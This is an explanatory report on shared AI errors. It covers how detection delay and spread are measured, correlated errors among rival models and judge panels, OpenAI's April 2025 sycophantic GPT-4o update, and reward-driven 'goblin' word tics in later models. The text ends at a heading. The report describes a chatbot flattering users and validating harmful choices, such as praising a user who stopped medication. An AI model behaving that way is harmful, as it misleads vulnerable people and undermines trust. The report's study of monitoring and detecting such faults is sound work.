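# Detection Delay and Spread of Shared AI Errors

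## How detection delay and spread are measured and how they combine

A shared error is one that recurs across many people or organisations because they rely on the same AI model, or on models that make similar mistakes. Chatbots and other general-purpose AI systems have made such errors possible on a large scale. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The damage from a shared error depends heavily on how long people take to notice it and how far it spreads in the meantime.

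The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is a small example of a shared AI error. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two articles from the 1950s whose digital scans merged words from neighbouring columns. They gave fragments of the old articles to language models, which are programs that continue a text with likely words. The earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently did, and the later GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 still did. The models most likely picked it up from CommonCrawl, a vast collection of scraped web pages used for training. By April 2025 the phrase had appeared in 22 papers, though a few may have got it through a mistranslation from Farsi. A pseudonymous chemist had flagged it in November 2022, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase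 of shady provenance makes the rounds*, yet the publisher Elsevier later defended the wording in one of its journals.

### Why models from different companies err alike

A reader who distrusted GPT-4o and checked with Claude 3.5 could have found the same phrase, although rival companies built the two models. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) describes three ways that models come to share errors. Developers may train different kinds of model on the same public dataset. They may build the same kind of model on nearly the same input variables. Or they may adapt one foundation model, a large general model, to different tasks, and its faults may pass into every adaptation. Li, Sarna and Lin work for the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, and they worry that several hospitals could each develop a drug-dosing tool from similar public data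 and all prescribe the wrong dose at once. In one of their tests, eight versions of a house-price model, each lacking a different input, still made errors that correlated moderately to strongly. They did not tune the models for accuracy, so the sizes of these correlations do not apply to commercial products.

Language models have web text in common. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four model families from different companies on 12,000 questions about the world's writing systems. Their accuracy varied, but they exaggerated and missed the same features of the same scripts. The proposed explanation is that all four developers draw on the same web text, which fits the pattern but has not been proven.

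Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs drawn from more than 350 models and measured how often both models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In a collection of 71 models this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a collection of 349 models it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, whoever had built them. One pair, from Google and the firm Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though no public statement links the two. Errors in the answer keys may explain part of the effect of accuracy, because two models that both give the right answer to a question with a wrong key are counted as making the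 same mistake.

Forecasting avoids faulty answer keys because events settle the answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) used 568 yes-or-no questions that resolved between January 2019 and December 2025 on Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities for future events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave one probability per question. The error was that probability minus the result, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlations for the other two pairs were 0.75 and 0.74, and the mean of all three was 0.77. All three models overestimated the probability of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

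Some of these events were in the models' training data, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with near certainty. The mean error correlation rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.78. By a standard formula, n sources with average error correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent sources, so three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent sources.

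The figure of 0.77 needs some care because some correlation would appear even among forecasters who had nothing in common. Each question has the same result for all three models, so an event that nobody could foresee pushes all three errors in the same direction. For comparison, Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but takes that range from an earlier study and did not measure it on these questions. Spiro lists overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and the common transformer design as possible causes, but does not separate their effects.

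To test whether the models' errors reached people, Spiro used the 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He compared each question's last crowd forecast before November 2022 with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved in the models' direction (correlation 0.20, p = 0.007), but a crowd that follows the news also moves towards the truth, as do the models. Once a regression allowed for the pull of the actual result, the models' own pull had a coefficient of 0.023 (p = 0.36). Chance alone would produce a value at least that large more than a third of the time.

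That null result is weak evidence of safety. With 179 questions, the test had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed, and a fair test would need about 500. The confidence interval, from −0.027 to 0.073, includes both no influence and a meaningful one. The Metaculus forecasters were also unusually good, with a mean squared error of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model, so they had little reason to defer to the models. The second reading was taken only about two months after the launch, and the "pull" was measured using models that did not yet exist.

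Before ChatGPT, the crowd's biases across five subject areas already resembled those of the models (correlation 0.87). Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, but with only 60 later questions, the change was well within what chance could produce. Spiro thinks the early match suggests that the models learned their errors from human writing. If so, a person who asks a model for a second opinion may get back a mistake that people were already making.

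### First notice, cause and correction

A shared error's duration has three parts. *Detection delay* runs from the first affected use of a system until someone recognises that something is wrong. *Time to cause* runs from then until someone knows what produced the error. *Time to correction* runs from that discovery until the system no longer produces the error. Detection delay depends mainly on who sees the output and whether they can judge it. Time to cause depends mainly on records and on how many other things changed in the same weeks. Time to correction depends mainly on how fast a repair reaches every copy of the system.

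Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is one of the few dated accounts of all three. On 5 August 2025 a fault began sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs, which degraded the answers. Users complained in early August, but the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. On 29 August a routine change to traffic distribution raised the affected share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on 18 September.

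If the early complaints concerned this fault, the detection delay was a matter of days, finding the cause took about four weeks, and the repair took another two weeks to reach every platform. The evidence was harder to interpret because two more faults began on 25 and 26 August and many users noticed nothing wrong.

A second case occurred in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. A change on 26 March 2026 was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. Human reviewers, automated reviews and several layers of tests all missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff who tried to reproduce it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* reports that finding the cause took over a week. The fix came on 10 April,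 fifteen days after the change, so the search took up about half of that time or more.

In these two cases, users could see the damage while they worked. In other cases, the result of a decision appears only later, as when a borrower defaults a year after the loan or a disease missed on a scan becomes apparent after months. The time between a decision and when its result can be observed is the *outcome delay*. If only the result reveals an error, the detection delay cannot be shorter than the outcome delay.

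### Spread and embedding

*Spread* is the growth over time in the number of decisions, products or documents that carry an error. In a *step release*, an update reaches an existing user base almost at once, so the number of affected uses per day is high from the first day, even without new customers. Both of Anthropic's faults arrived this way. *Gradual adoption* is slower at the start because organisations take up a system one after another, and the number of affected uses per day grows as they do. *Copying* can spread an error without further use of the system. Someone pastes an answer into a paper, a web page or a program, and others copy it from there, including developers who collect text to train the next model.

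An error is *embedded* once it has entered decisions, infrastructure or training data, so that fixing its source no longer removes it. The *residue* is what remains of the error after that fix.

An error becomes embedded in a decision once someone acts on it. If a firm rejects an applicant because of a model's error, repairing the model does not reopen the application. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. With 20 firms, each using a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, the share would have been 0.3%. The gap overstates the effect of shared errors, because some of the excluded applicants must have been poor matches whom any competent ranker would have placed low. Whether a common system harms applicants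 on balance is also disputed.

Errors persist differently in infrastructure. Code that a programmer accepted from a faulty assistant stays in the product until someone finds it, and other code comes to depend on it. A developer could remove the microscopy phrase from training data by filtering out every page that contains it, but as Snoswell and colleagues point out, that filter would also delete the articles that explain the mistake.

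### The arithmetic of first recognition

If each affected use has the same small chance p of leading someone to recognise the error, the first recognition comes, on average, at use number 1/p. With p = 1/1,000, that is the thousandth use. Faster adoption shortens the detection delay in days but does not change the average number of uses that carry the error. The actual number varies widely, with a one in ten chance that recognition comes within the first 105 uses and a one in twenty chance that it takes about 3,000 or more.

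Even a fairly obvious error can easily have a p of 1/1,000. If one user in ten notices the error, one in twenty of those users reports it, and one report in five reaches somebody who takes it seriously, p is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001.

Outcome delay changes the result completely. Let D be the outcome delay and T the time in which total use doubles. By the time the outcomes of the first 1/p uses have appeared, use has gone on growing for D more days, so the number of affected uses at first recognition is

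(1/p) × 2^(D/T).

With p = 1/1,000 and a doubling time T of 30 days, a delay D of 5 days gives about 1,120 uses. A delay of 180 days allows six doublings and gives 64,000. A step release has no doubling, so the count is 1/p plus D times the daily number of affected uses. The table compares the two cases, using an illustrative 10,000 affected uses a day for the step release.

| Outcome delay | Affected uses at first recognition, use doubling every 30 days | Affected uses at first recognition, step release at 10,000 a day |
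|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 days | 1,120 | 51,000 |
| 30 days | 2,000 | 301,000 |
| 90 days | 8,000 | 901,000 |
| 180 days | 64,000 | 1,801,000 |

Time to cause and time to correction count in the same way as detection delay, because the system keeps producing the error while people look for the cause and fix it. Fifteen more days raise the 1,120 uses in the second row to about 1,590 under gradual adoption, and add 150,000 uses in the step release.

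Trapman and Bootsma (2008) do a similar calculation for epidemics in *A useful relationship between epidemiology and queueing theory*. They ask, for example, how many animals on a farm have caught swine fever when someone first detects it. Each infected animal infects others at a rate λ and is detected at a rate δ, so the next event is a detection with probability δ/(λ + δ) and otherwise a new infection. The total number infected by the first detection therefore follows the same geometric distribution as the wait for a first recognition above, with δ/(λ + δ) in place of p. Its mean is 1 + λ/δ.

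Speed does matter in this model. If λ is 0.5 a day and δ is 0.05, the farmer finds the disease after 11 animals on average. If the infection spreads twice as fast and the farmer watches no more closely, the average rises to 21. The effect of speed depends on what triggers recognition. When each use has its own chance of revealing the error, as when a person reads each answer, the average number of affected uses stays at 1/p however fast the error spreads. When recognition depends on elapsed time, as with a quarterly audit or a journalist who looks into a product now and then, each doubling of speed roughly doubles that number.

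Trapman and Bootsma also conclude that, because a single parameter fixes the distribution of the number of infected animals at detection, that number cannot show whether the disease spread fast or the farmer was slow to detect it. To separate the two, an investigator needs other evidence, such as the date of the first infection. For an AI system, that requires logs going back to the first affected use.

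### Errors visible only in the statistics

A reader can recognize a nonsense phrase as an error from a single case. Many other errors only make a familiar bad outcome more common, so someone has to track how often that outcome occurs to detect them. If 5% of patients with some condition deteriorate anyway and a faulty tool raises the share to 6%, no single patient's decline shows that the tool is at fault.

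Gary Lorden, a statistician, worked out in 1971 how quickly such a watch can succeed. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, credits him with the first theory of the worst case. He measured false alarms by the average number of cases between them when nothing has changed, here called g, and looked for the rule with the shortest delay at the least favourable moment of change. For large g the shortest possible delay, counted in cases, is about

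ln(g) / KL.

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one case supplies, on average, that the new rate applies rather than the old one. For a rate that moves from a to b, it equals b × ln(b/a) + (1 − b) × ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)). *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that a detector with few false alarms must collect ln(g) units of evidence before it raises an alarm, and each case supplies KL units. A procedure called CUSUM comes close to the minimum delay this implies. It adds up the evidence case by case, never lets the total fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

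With g = 1,000, detection requires 6.9 units of evidence. A rise from 5% to 6% supplies about 0.001 units per case, so detection takes about 7,000 cases. A rise from 5% to 10% is five times as large and supplies about 0.021 units per case, so detection takes about 330 cases, roughly a twentieth as many.

The 7,000 figure is only a rough estimate, and it exceeds g. A monitor that gave a false alarm every 1,000 cases would usually ring well before the 7,000th, and there would be little to show whether the alarm was genuine. It is safer to say that after about 7,000 cases the data favour the higher rate by roughly 1,000 to 1. Lorden's result is a limit for a fixed change as false alarms become ever rarer. It can fail when the change is very small, and *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) re-examines it for changes that shrink as g grows.

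Detection delay depends as much on the signal being monitored as on the number of cases. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* applies the formula to the point in an answer where a language model starts making things up. With 33 measurements per token (a word or part of a word), each token provides about 3.5 units of evidence, and the theoretical minimum delay at g = 100 is 1.3 tokens. For the small rise described above, a hospital that tracks only whether patients deteriorate has a signal about 3,500 times weaker.

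A clinic with 20 relevant patients a day would need 350 days to collect 7,000 cases, while fifty such clinics that pooled their records would need a week. Wide use therefore produces evidence of a shared error quickly, but only someone who can see all the records can use it. Smaller errors also do more total harm than larger ones before anyone can detect them. By the 7,000th case, the rise to 6% has caused about 70 extra bad outcomes, while the rise to 10% has caused about 17 by the 330th case. If the outcomes take 180 days to appear and use doubles every 30 days, both numbers grow 64-fold, to about 4,500 and 1,100.

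### When no unaffected group is left

The calculation above takes the old rate of 5% as known. In practice, the normal rate comes either from the past or from people who do not use the system. Suppose half of all clinics adopt the same tool, and their rate of bad outcomes rises from 5% to 6% that year. If the rate at the other clinics stays at 5%, the tool may be the cause. If it rises to 6% there too, the cause is probably something else, such as an older group of patients or a new way of recording cases. Once every clinic has the tool, the only comparison left is with earlier years, which differ in many ways besides the tool.

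Spiro had this problem. ChatGPT became available to every forecaster at once, leaving no group without access, so the study had to compare each question with its own history. News also moved the forecasts over those months, and the study could separate its effect from ChatGPT's only by assuming how news moves forecasts, which is why it needed the regression.

Releasing a change to all users in a single day leaves no unaffected group for comparison, which is one reason to release in stages (covered in a later section). The August 2025 fault did leave a rough comparison group, since most requests still went to the right servers. That group made the complaints look contradictory to anyone reading them one by one. Sorting the answers by server would have given the clearest evidence available, but Anthropic reports that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had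 not submitted as feedback.

### Agreement between models as evidence

When there is no unaffected group to compare against, a second AI model seems the obvious check. Developers already use models as judges to pick the better of two answers or decide whether an answer is correct, and they often take agreement among several judges as a sign that the verdict is right. That agreement is weaker evidence when the judges tend to make the same errors.

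Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three strong recent models from rival companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, as judges on 400 pairs of answers that had a trusted verdict. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, the three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from a single company, and adjusting for the difficulty of each pair hardly changed the correlation. The experiment does not identify the cause. Adding five smaller, weaker models to a panel of six strong ones raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8, since strong and weak models share few errors. But the three strong models alone reached correct majority verdicts more often,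 93.3% against 91.5%, so a more independent panel is not always more accurate.

Larger panels do not solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge, for 1,000 items, whether one sentence follows from another. The reference verdict was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and the formula caps any panel with the same correlation at about 2.6, whatever its size. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same quality, and the votes alone could not show which unanimous verdicts were wrong. People often disagree on these items, so some of the "errors" are matters of opinion, and the gap may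 be smaller on questions with firm answers.

Kim and colleagues found the same weakness in models used as judges. A judge model gives credit for wrong answers that it would have given itself. It therefore overrates less accurate models, especially those from its own company, and comparisons based on its verdicts hide the errors it shares with the models it judges.

### Limits of the formulas

Exponential growth ends once most potential users have adopted a system, and the step-release sum then gives the better estimate. With a doubling time of 10 days and an outcome delay of a year, the formula gives about 100 trillion affected uses, which no product will reach. Trapman and Bootsma state the same condition for epidemics, where their result holds while the infected are few compared with the population.

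Uneven reporting distorts the estimates more, because it makes p hard to know and unstable over time. The value 1/p still holds when users differ, as long as they arrive in random order. If one user in a hundred recognises the error one time in ten and the rest never do, p is still one in a thousand. But 1/p fails when the order is not random, for example when experts adopt a system last or avoid it. It also fails when the same people use the system repeatedly. Someone who missed an error once will probably miss it again, so a thousand uses by ten people provide far fewer than a thousand independent chances to catch it. After the first public report, p usually jumps because others know what to look for, so later complaints are poor evidence of how visible the error was before the report.

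## A flattering ChatGPT update withdrawn within days

In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made the chatbot flatter users and agree with them far too readily, which researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, released the update to hundreds of millions of people in about a day and began withdrawing it three days later. Anyone could recognise the fault without special knowledge, so it was about as easy to detect as a shared error can be. The correction was fast but incomplete.

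### From release to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. The company told users only of "subtle changes to the way it responds", in a release note that BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025) reprinted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. He also conceded that it still "glazes too much", slang for lavishing praise, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) noted the next day.

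Complaints filled social media over the weekend. Fortune described a screenshot in which the model cheered on a person who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more serious reports, including one in which ChatGPT said it was proud of a user who had stopped taking medication and heard radio signals through the walls. Some users were deliberately provoking the model, and people share the worst answers they get, so the screenshots show what the model could produce but little about how often it did.

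By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, as a stopgap. Altman wrote the same evening that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. Free users had the earlier version by Tuesday morning, and paying users were due to get it later that day. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on Tuesday night and a longer one on 2 May.

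The detection delay was therefore about three days if measured to when the company recognized the problem, and a day or less if measured to the first user complaints. Unusually, OpenAI decided on Sunday to restore the old version, before its teams met on Monday to work out what had gone wrong. In the Anthropic cases, users went on getting bad answers while engineers searched for the cause. Here the search did not prolong the problem for users, because OpenAI could discard the whole update without knowing which part was at fault.

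### What changed in training

According to OpenAI's longer account of how it updates a model, the model first learns from a broad set of good example answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

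The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included fresher training data and changed how the model used memory, which carries over details from a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Memory also made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

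A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If training adds the thumbs ratings with weight w, the frank answer totals 0.8 + 0.5w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.9w, so the frank answer scores higher only when w is below 0.5. At w = 0.4 the frank answer leads 1.00 to 0.96, and at w = 0.6 it trails 1.10 to 1.14. Three changes that each had the same effect as adding 0.2 to w would pass if tested alone but reverse the ranking when combined. OpenAI tests many adjustments independently before merging them into one update. It has not published its weights, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

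### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI's offline evaluations, the fixed sets of questions that it runs before a release, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. None of the evaluations used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's own rules for model behaviour required its models to avoid it. Its rival Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

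The A/B test gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The winning candidate, which staff called HH, got more favourable responses, and its users were more likely to come back daily. But the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped train the model. If the training had taught the model to please people in the moment, it was bound to do well on a test of the same thing.

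Experiments since then support part of this explanation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who used the flattering model rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also felt more certain that they were in the right and less inclined to repair the relationship.

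Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got a different result when they made an ordinary, already mildly flattering model more flattering. Participants found the more flattering version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Perhaps people like about as much flattery as commercial models already give. If so, flattery alone may not explain why HH won. Its other improvements may have helped, and an A/B test that compares whole versions cannot separate their effect from that of flattery.

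Human testers came closer to finding the fault. OpenAI wrote that some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that they worried more about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. If they are right, people inside the company had recognised the fault before the full release. On either account, OpenAI chose favourable numbers over a few subjective judgements, which it later described as the wrong call.

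### How many people the update reached

OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The flattering version was fully in place for about four days, from Friday to Monday, and partly in place on the days before and after. If every weekly user had opened ChatGPT on one random day of the week, the flattering version would have reached 4/7 of them in those four days, or about 286 million people. With two random days each, it would have reached about 429 million, and with three, about 486 million. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention hundreds of millions of users a day, which points towards the higher figures.

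These numbers are calculated as if usage were the same every day of the week and everyone used the default model, though subscribers could choose others. Monday is also counted as a full day of exposure, although the stopgap had already softened the model's tone by then. A reasonable estimate is that 300 to 500 million people could have encountered the fault. The number whose decisions were affected by the flattery is unknown and surely much smaller.

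If this step release had stayed in place for a month, it would have affected hardly any more people but more than seven times as many conversations.

### Why detection was fast

Users could see the fault in ordinary conversation, without waiting for an outcome. Someone who proposed a café that serves soggy cereal and was told the idea "has potential" could tell at once that the praise was worthless, and could convince others with a single screenshot. Users could also compare the model with the one they had used a week earlier.

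ChatGPT had 200 million users a day, so even if each had only a one-in-a-million chance of recognising the problem, the first would have done so in less than ten minutes. Most of the three days therefore went on confirming the problem, as OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend until it was satisfied that the complaints reflected a real fault.

OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly because it ran every copy of the model and still had the old version. Changing the system prompt alone could not have fixed the problem. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive whom The Decoder cites, argued that sycophancy acquired in training is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and that instructions cannot simply switch it off.

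### What the rollback left in place

OpenAI restored a version from late March, which staff called GG, and described it as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates also covered GG. The company had not wanted to restore an earlier version because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the latest and largest increase in flattery but kept the one before it.

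OpenAI had warnings in March, when Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. In August it made a less validating model, GPT-5, the default.

People allege far more serious harms from those months than bad business advice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April. He had begun discussing suicide with the chatbot in March, so the update of 25 April cannot be the whole explanation.

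These cases have no comparison group, and some people among hundreds of millions would have had a crisis anyway. OpenAI later found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, but that figure does not show how many of them the chatbot made worse. An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found the worst mental and social outcomes among the heaviest users. Heavy use may cause distress, or distressed people may use the chatbot more.

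There is also evidence that flattering advice does less damage to ordinary decisions than experts feared. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make choices about matters such as investments and donations, some after a chat with a model and some without. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% expected the chats to strengthen people's existing leanings. On average the chats weakened those leanings, apparently because the model raised useful points people had overlooked. Greater flattery reduced this benefit. But the tasks were short and unemotional, so they provide little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day.

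Restoring an old model also does not undo the effects of advice that people have already taken. A July 2025 Georgetown Law brief listed as an open question how OpenAI had informed users that some answers might have validated their doubts or fuelled their anger. It noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and arranged no independent check.

### Flattery in later models

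Milder sycophancy persisted. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models on posts from a web forum where readers judge whether the writer behaved badly. In cases where readers had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every one gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. The trend since 2024 was slightly upward but not statistically significant. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives Google's Gemini models mean sycophancy scores of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0.

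Tests that use single questions may understate the problem. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, across six models, sycophancy rose by an average of 12.8 percentage points in exchanges of several turns, while accuracy fell by 6.3 points. Sycophancy also varies by subject. Anthropic found it in 38% of Claude conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

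*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were often sycophantic by default. Telling them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy but made them colder. In conversations that tested for coldness, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 5.5% to 41.8%.

Public complaints forced OpenAI to withdraw the overly flattering update in April 2025, but four months later complaints about coldness pushed the company the other way. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, many users said that ChatGPT had lost its warmth, and OpenAI quickly brought the old model back for paying customers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that in October Altman promised a version that behaved more like what people had liked about GPT-4o.

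### Whether anyone would have noticed a slower change

If OpenAI had delivered the same change in five equal steps, a few weeks apart, each A/B test would have compared the new version only with the one before it, and the new version might have scored better each time. Users comparing consecutive versions would have seen a fifth of the difference. As the earlier example of bad outcomes in a clinic showed, a shift one-fifth as large can take about twenty times as many cases to detect.

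Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, come close to testing how people judge a model when they have no other version to compare it with. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and assigned each of about 400 participants to one version, either to discuss policy or to get help writing emails. In separate tests that repeatedly challenged the model's answers, the ordinary version was right 59.6% of the time and the most flattering one 8.7%. Participants' ratings of respect, trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between those two. They rated a version told to put accuracy first, which was right 81.9% of the time, as less respectful and less satisfying. With about 50 people per version in each study, the comparison could have missed a modest difference, but ratings of this kind would be a poor way to detect a gradual decline in accuracy.

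The March version is the nearest real example. It was flattering enough for Altman to include it in his apology, yet OpenAI went back to it to fix its successor. A gradual change would probably have lasted at least as long, unless someone regularly asked each new version the same questions and compared its answers with those of a model from months before. Outsiders cannot easily do this for GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) points out that OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, and that the most recent fixed copy it offers developers dates from November 2024, before either flattering update.

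## Odd words that passed from one model generation to the next

The flattering update of April 2025 arrived in a single step, so users could compare ChatGPT with the previous week's version. Another fault in OpenAI's models grew over several releases. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes how the company searched for the cause. These mentions rarely hurt anyone, but a harmful habit could pass from model to model in the same way.

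### A rise that looked harmless

In November, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar with them, and OpenAI began to check the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time, but it now thinks the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1.

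Counting words is a fast way to find such a fault if someone knows which word to count. Suppose "goblin" normally appears in one answer in 10,000 (an invented figure, since OpenAI did not give the real one). By Lorden's formula from the first section, with g = 1,000, it takes about 67,000 answers to detect a 175% rise, and ChatGPT writes that many in less than a minute. A monitor that watched 100,000 words at once, with no more false alarms in total, would need only about 2.7 times as many answers, because the evidence required grows with the logarithm of g. But every new model uses many words more or less often than the last one did, mostly for harmless reasons, and the monitor would flag all of these changes.

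Employees and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had launched by mid-March 2026, so the company investigated again. It found that the creatures clustered among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it. OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread more evenly.

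### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI then examined the reward signals used in reinforcement learning. Using Codex, its programming agent, the company compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal it had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, scoring the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

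By chance, a signal would favour the creatures in about half of the datasets. OpenAI did not say how many datasets it audited, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21 (16 of 21), and chance alone would produce 16 or more of 21 only about 1.3% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the investigators picked out the most suspicious signal after the fact. The signal rewarded playfulness, as intended, but it also rewarded creatures. This did not result from a programming mistake of the kind that the next section covers.

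OpenAI attributes the rest to a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to mention goblins, so the model writes about goblins more often. The company then uses some of the model's answers as examples for *supervised fine-tuning*, the stage in which a model learns to imitate good answers. A model trained on those examples has a stronger habit, and its own answers can become examples too.

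Small effects compound quickly in such a loop. Suppose one playful answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and each round of training raises the odds of such an answer by 10%. After 20 rounds, the rate is nearly 7 in 1,000. If the company fine-tunes the next model on those answers, that model starts at about the same rate, and another 20 rounds raise it to about 43 in 1,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how a preference too weak to attract attention in any one round can change a model's vocabulary over two generations.

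The reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was in place, but the habit spread to the other personalities too. All the personalities run on the same weights, and choosing one only adds an instruction, so reinforcement learning under one instruction can change the answers under the others. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that those without the Nerdy instruction rose by nearly the same proportion as those with it.

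The words could also pass between model generations through reused answers. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics. OpenAI did not describe a training run without the reward, or one without the reused answers, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### A new model started training before anyone found the cause

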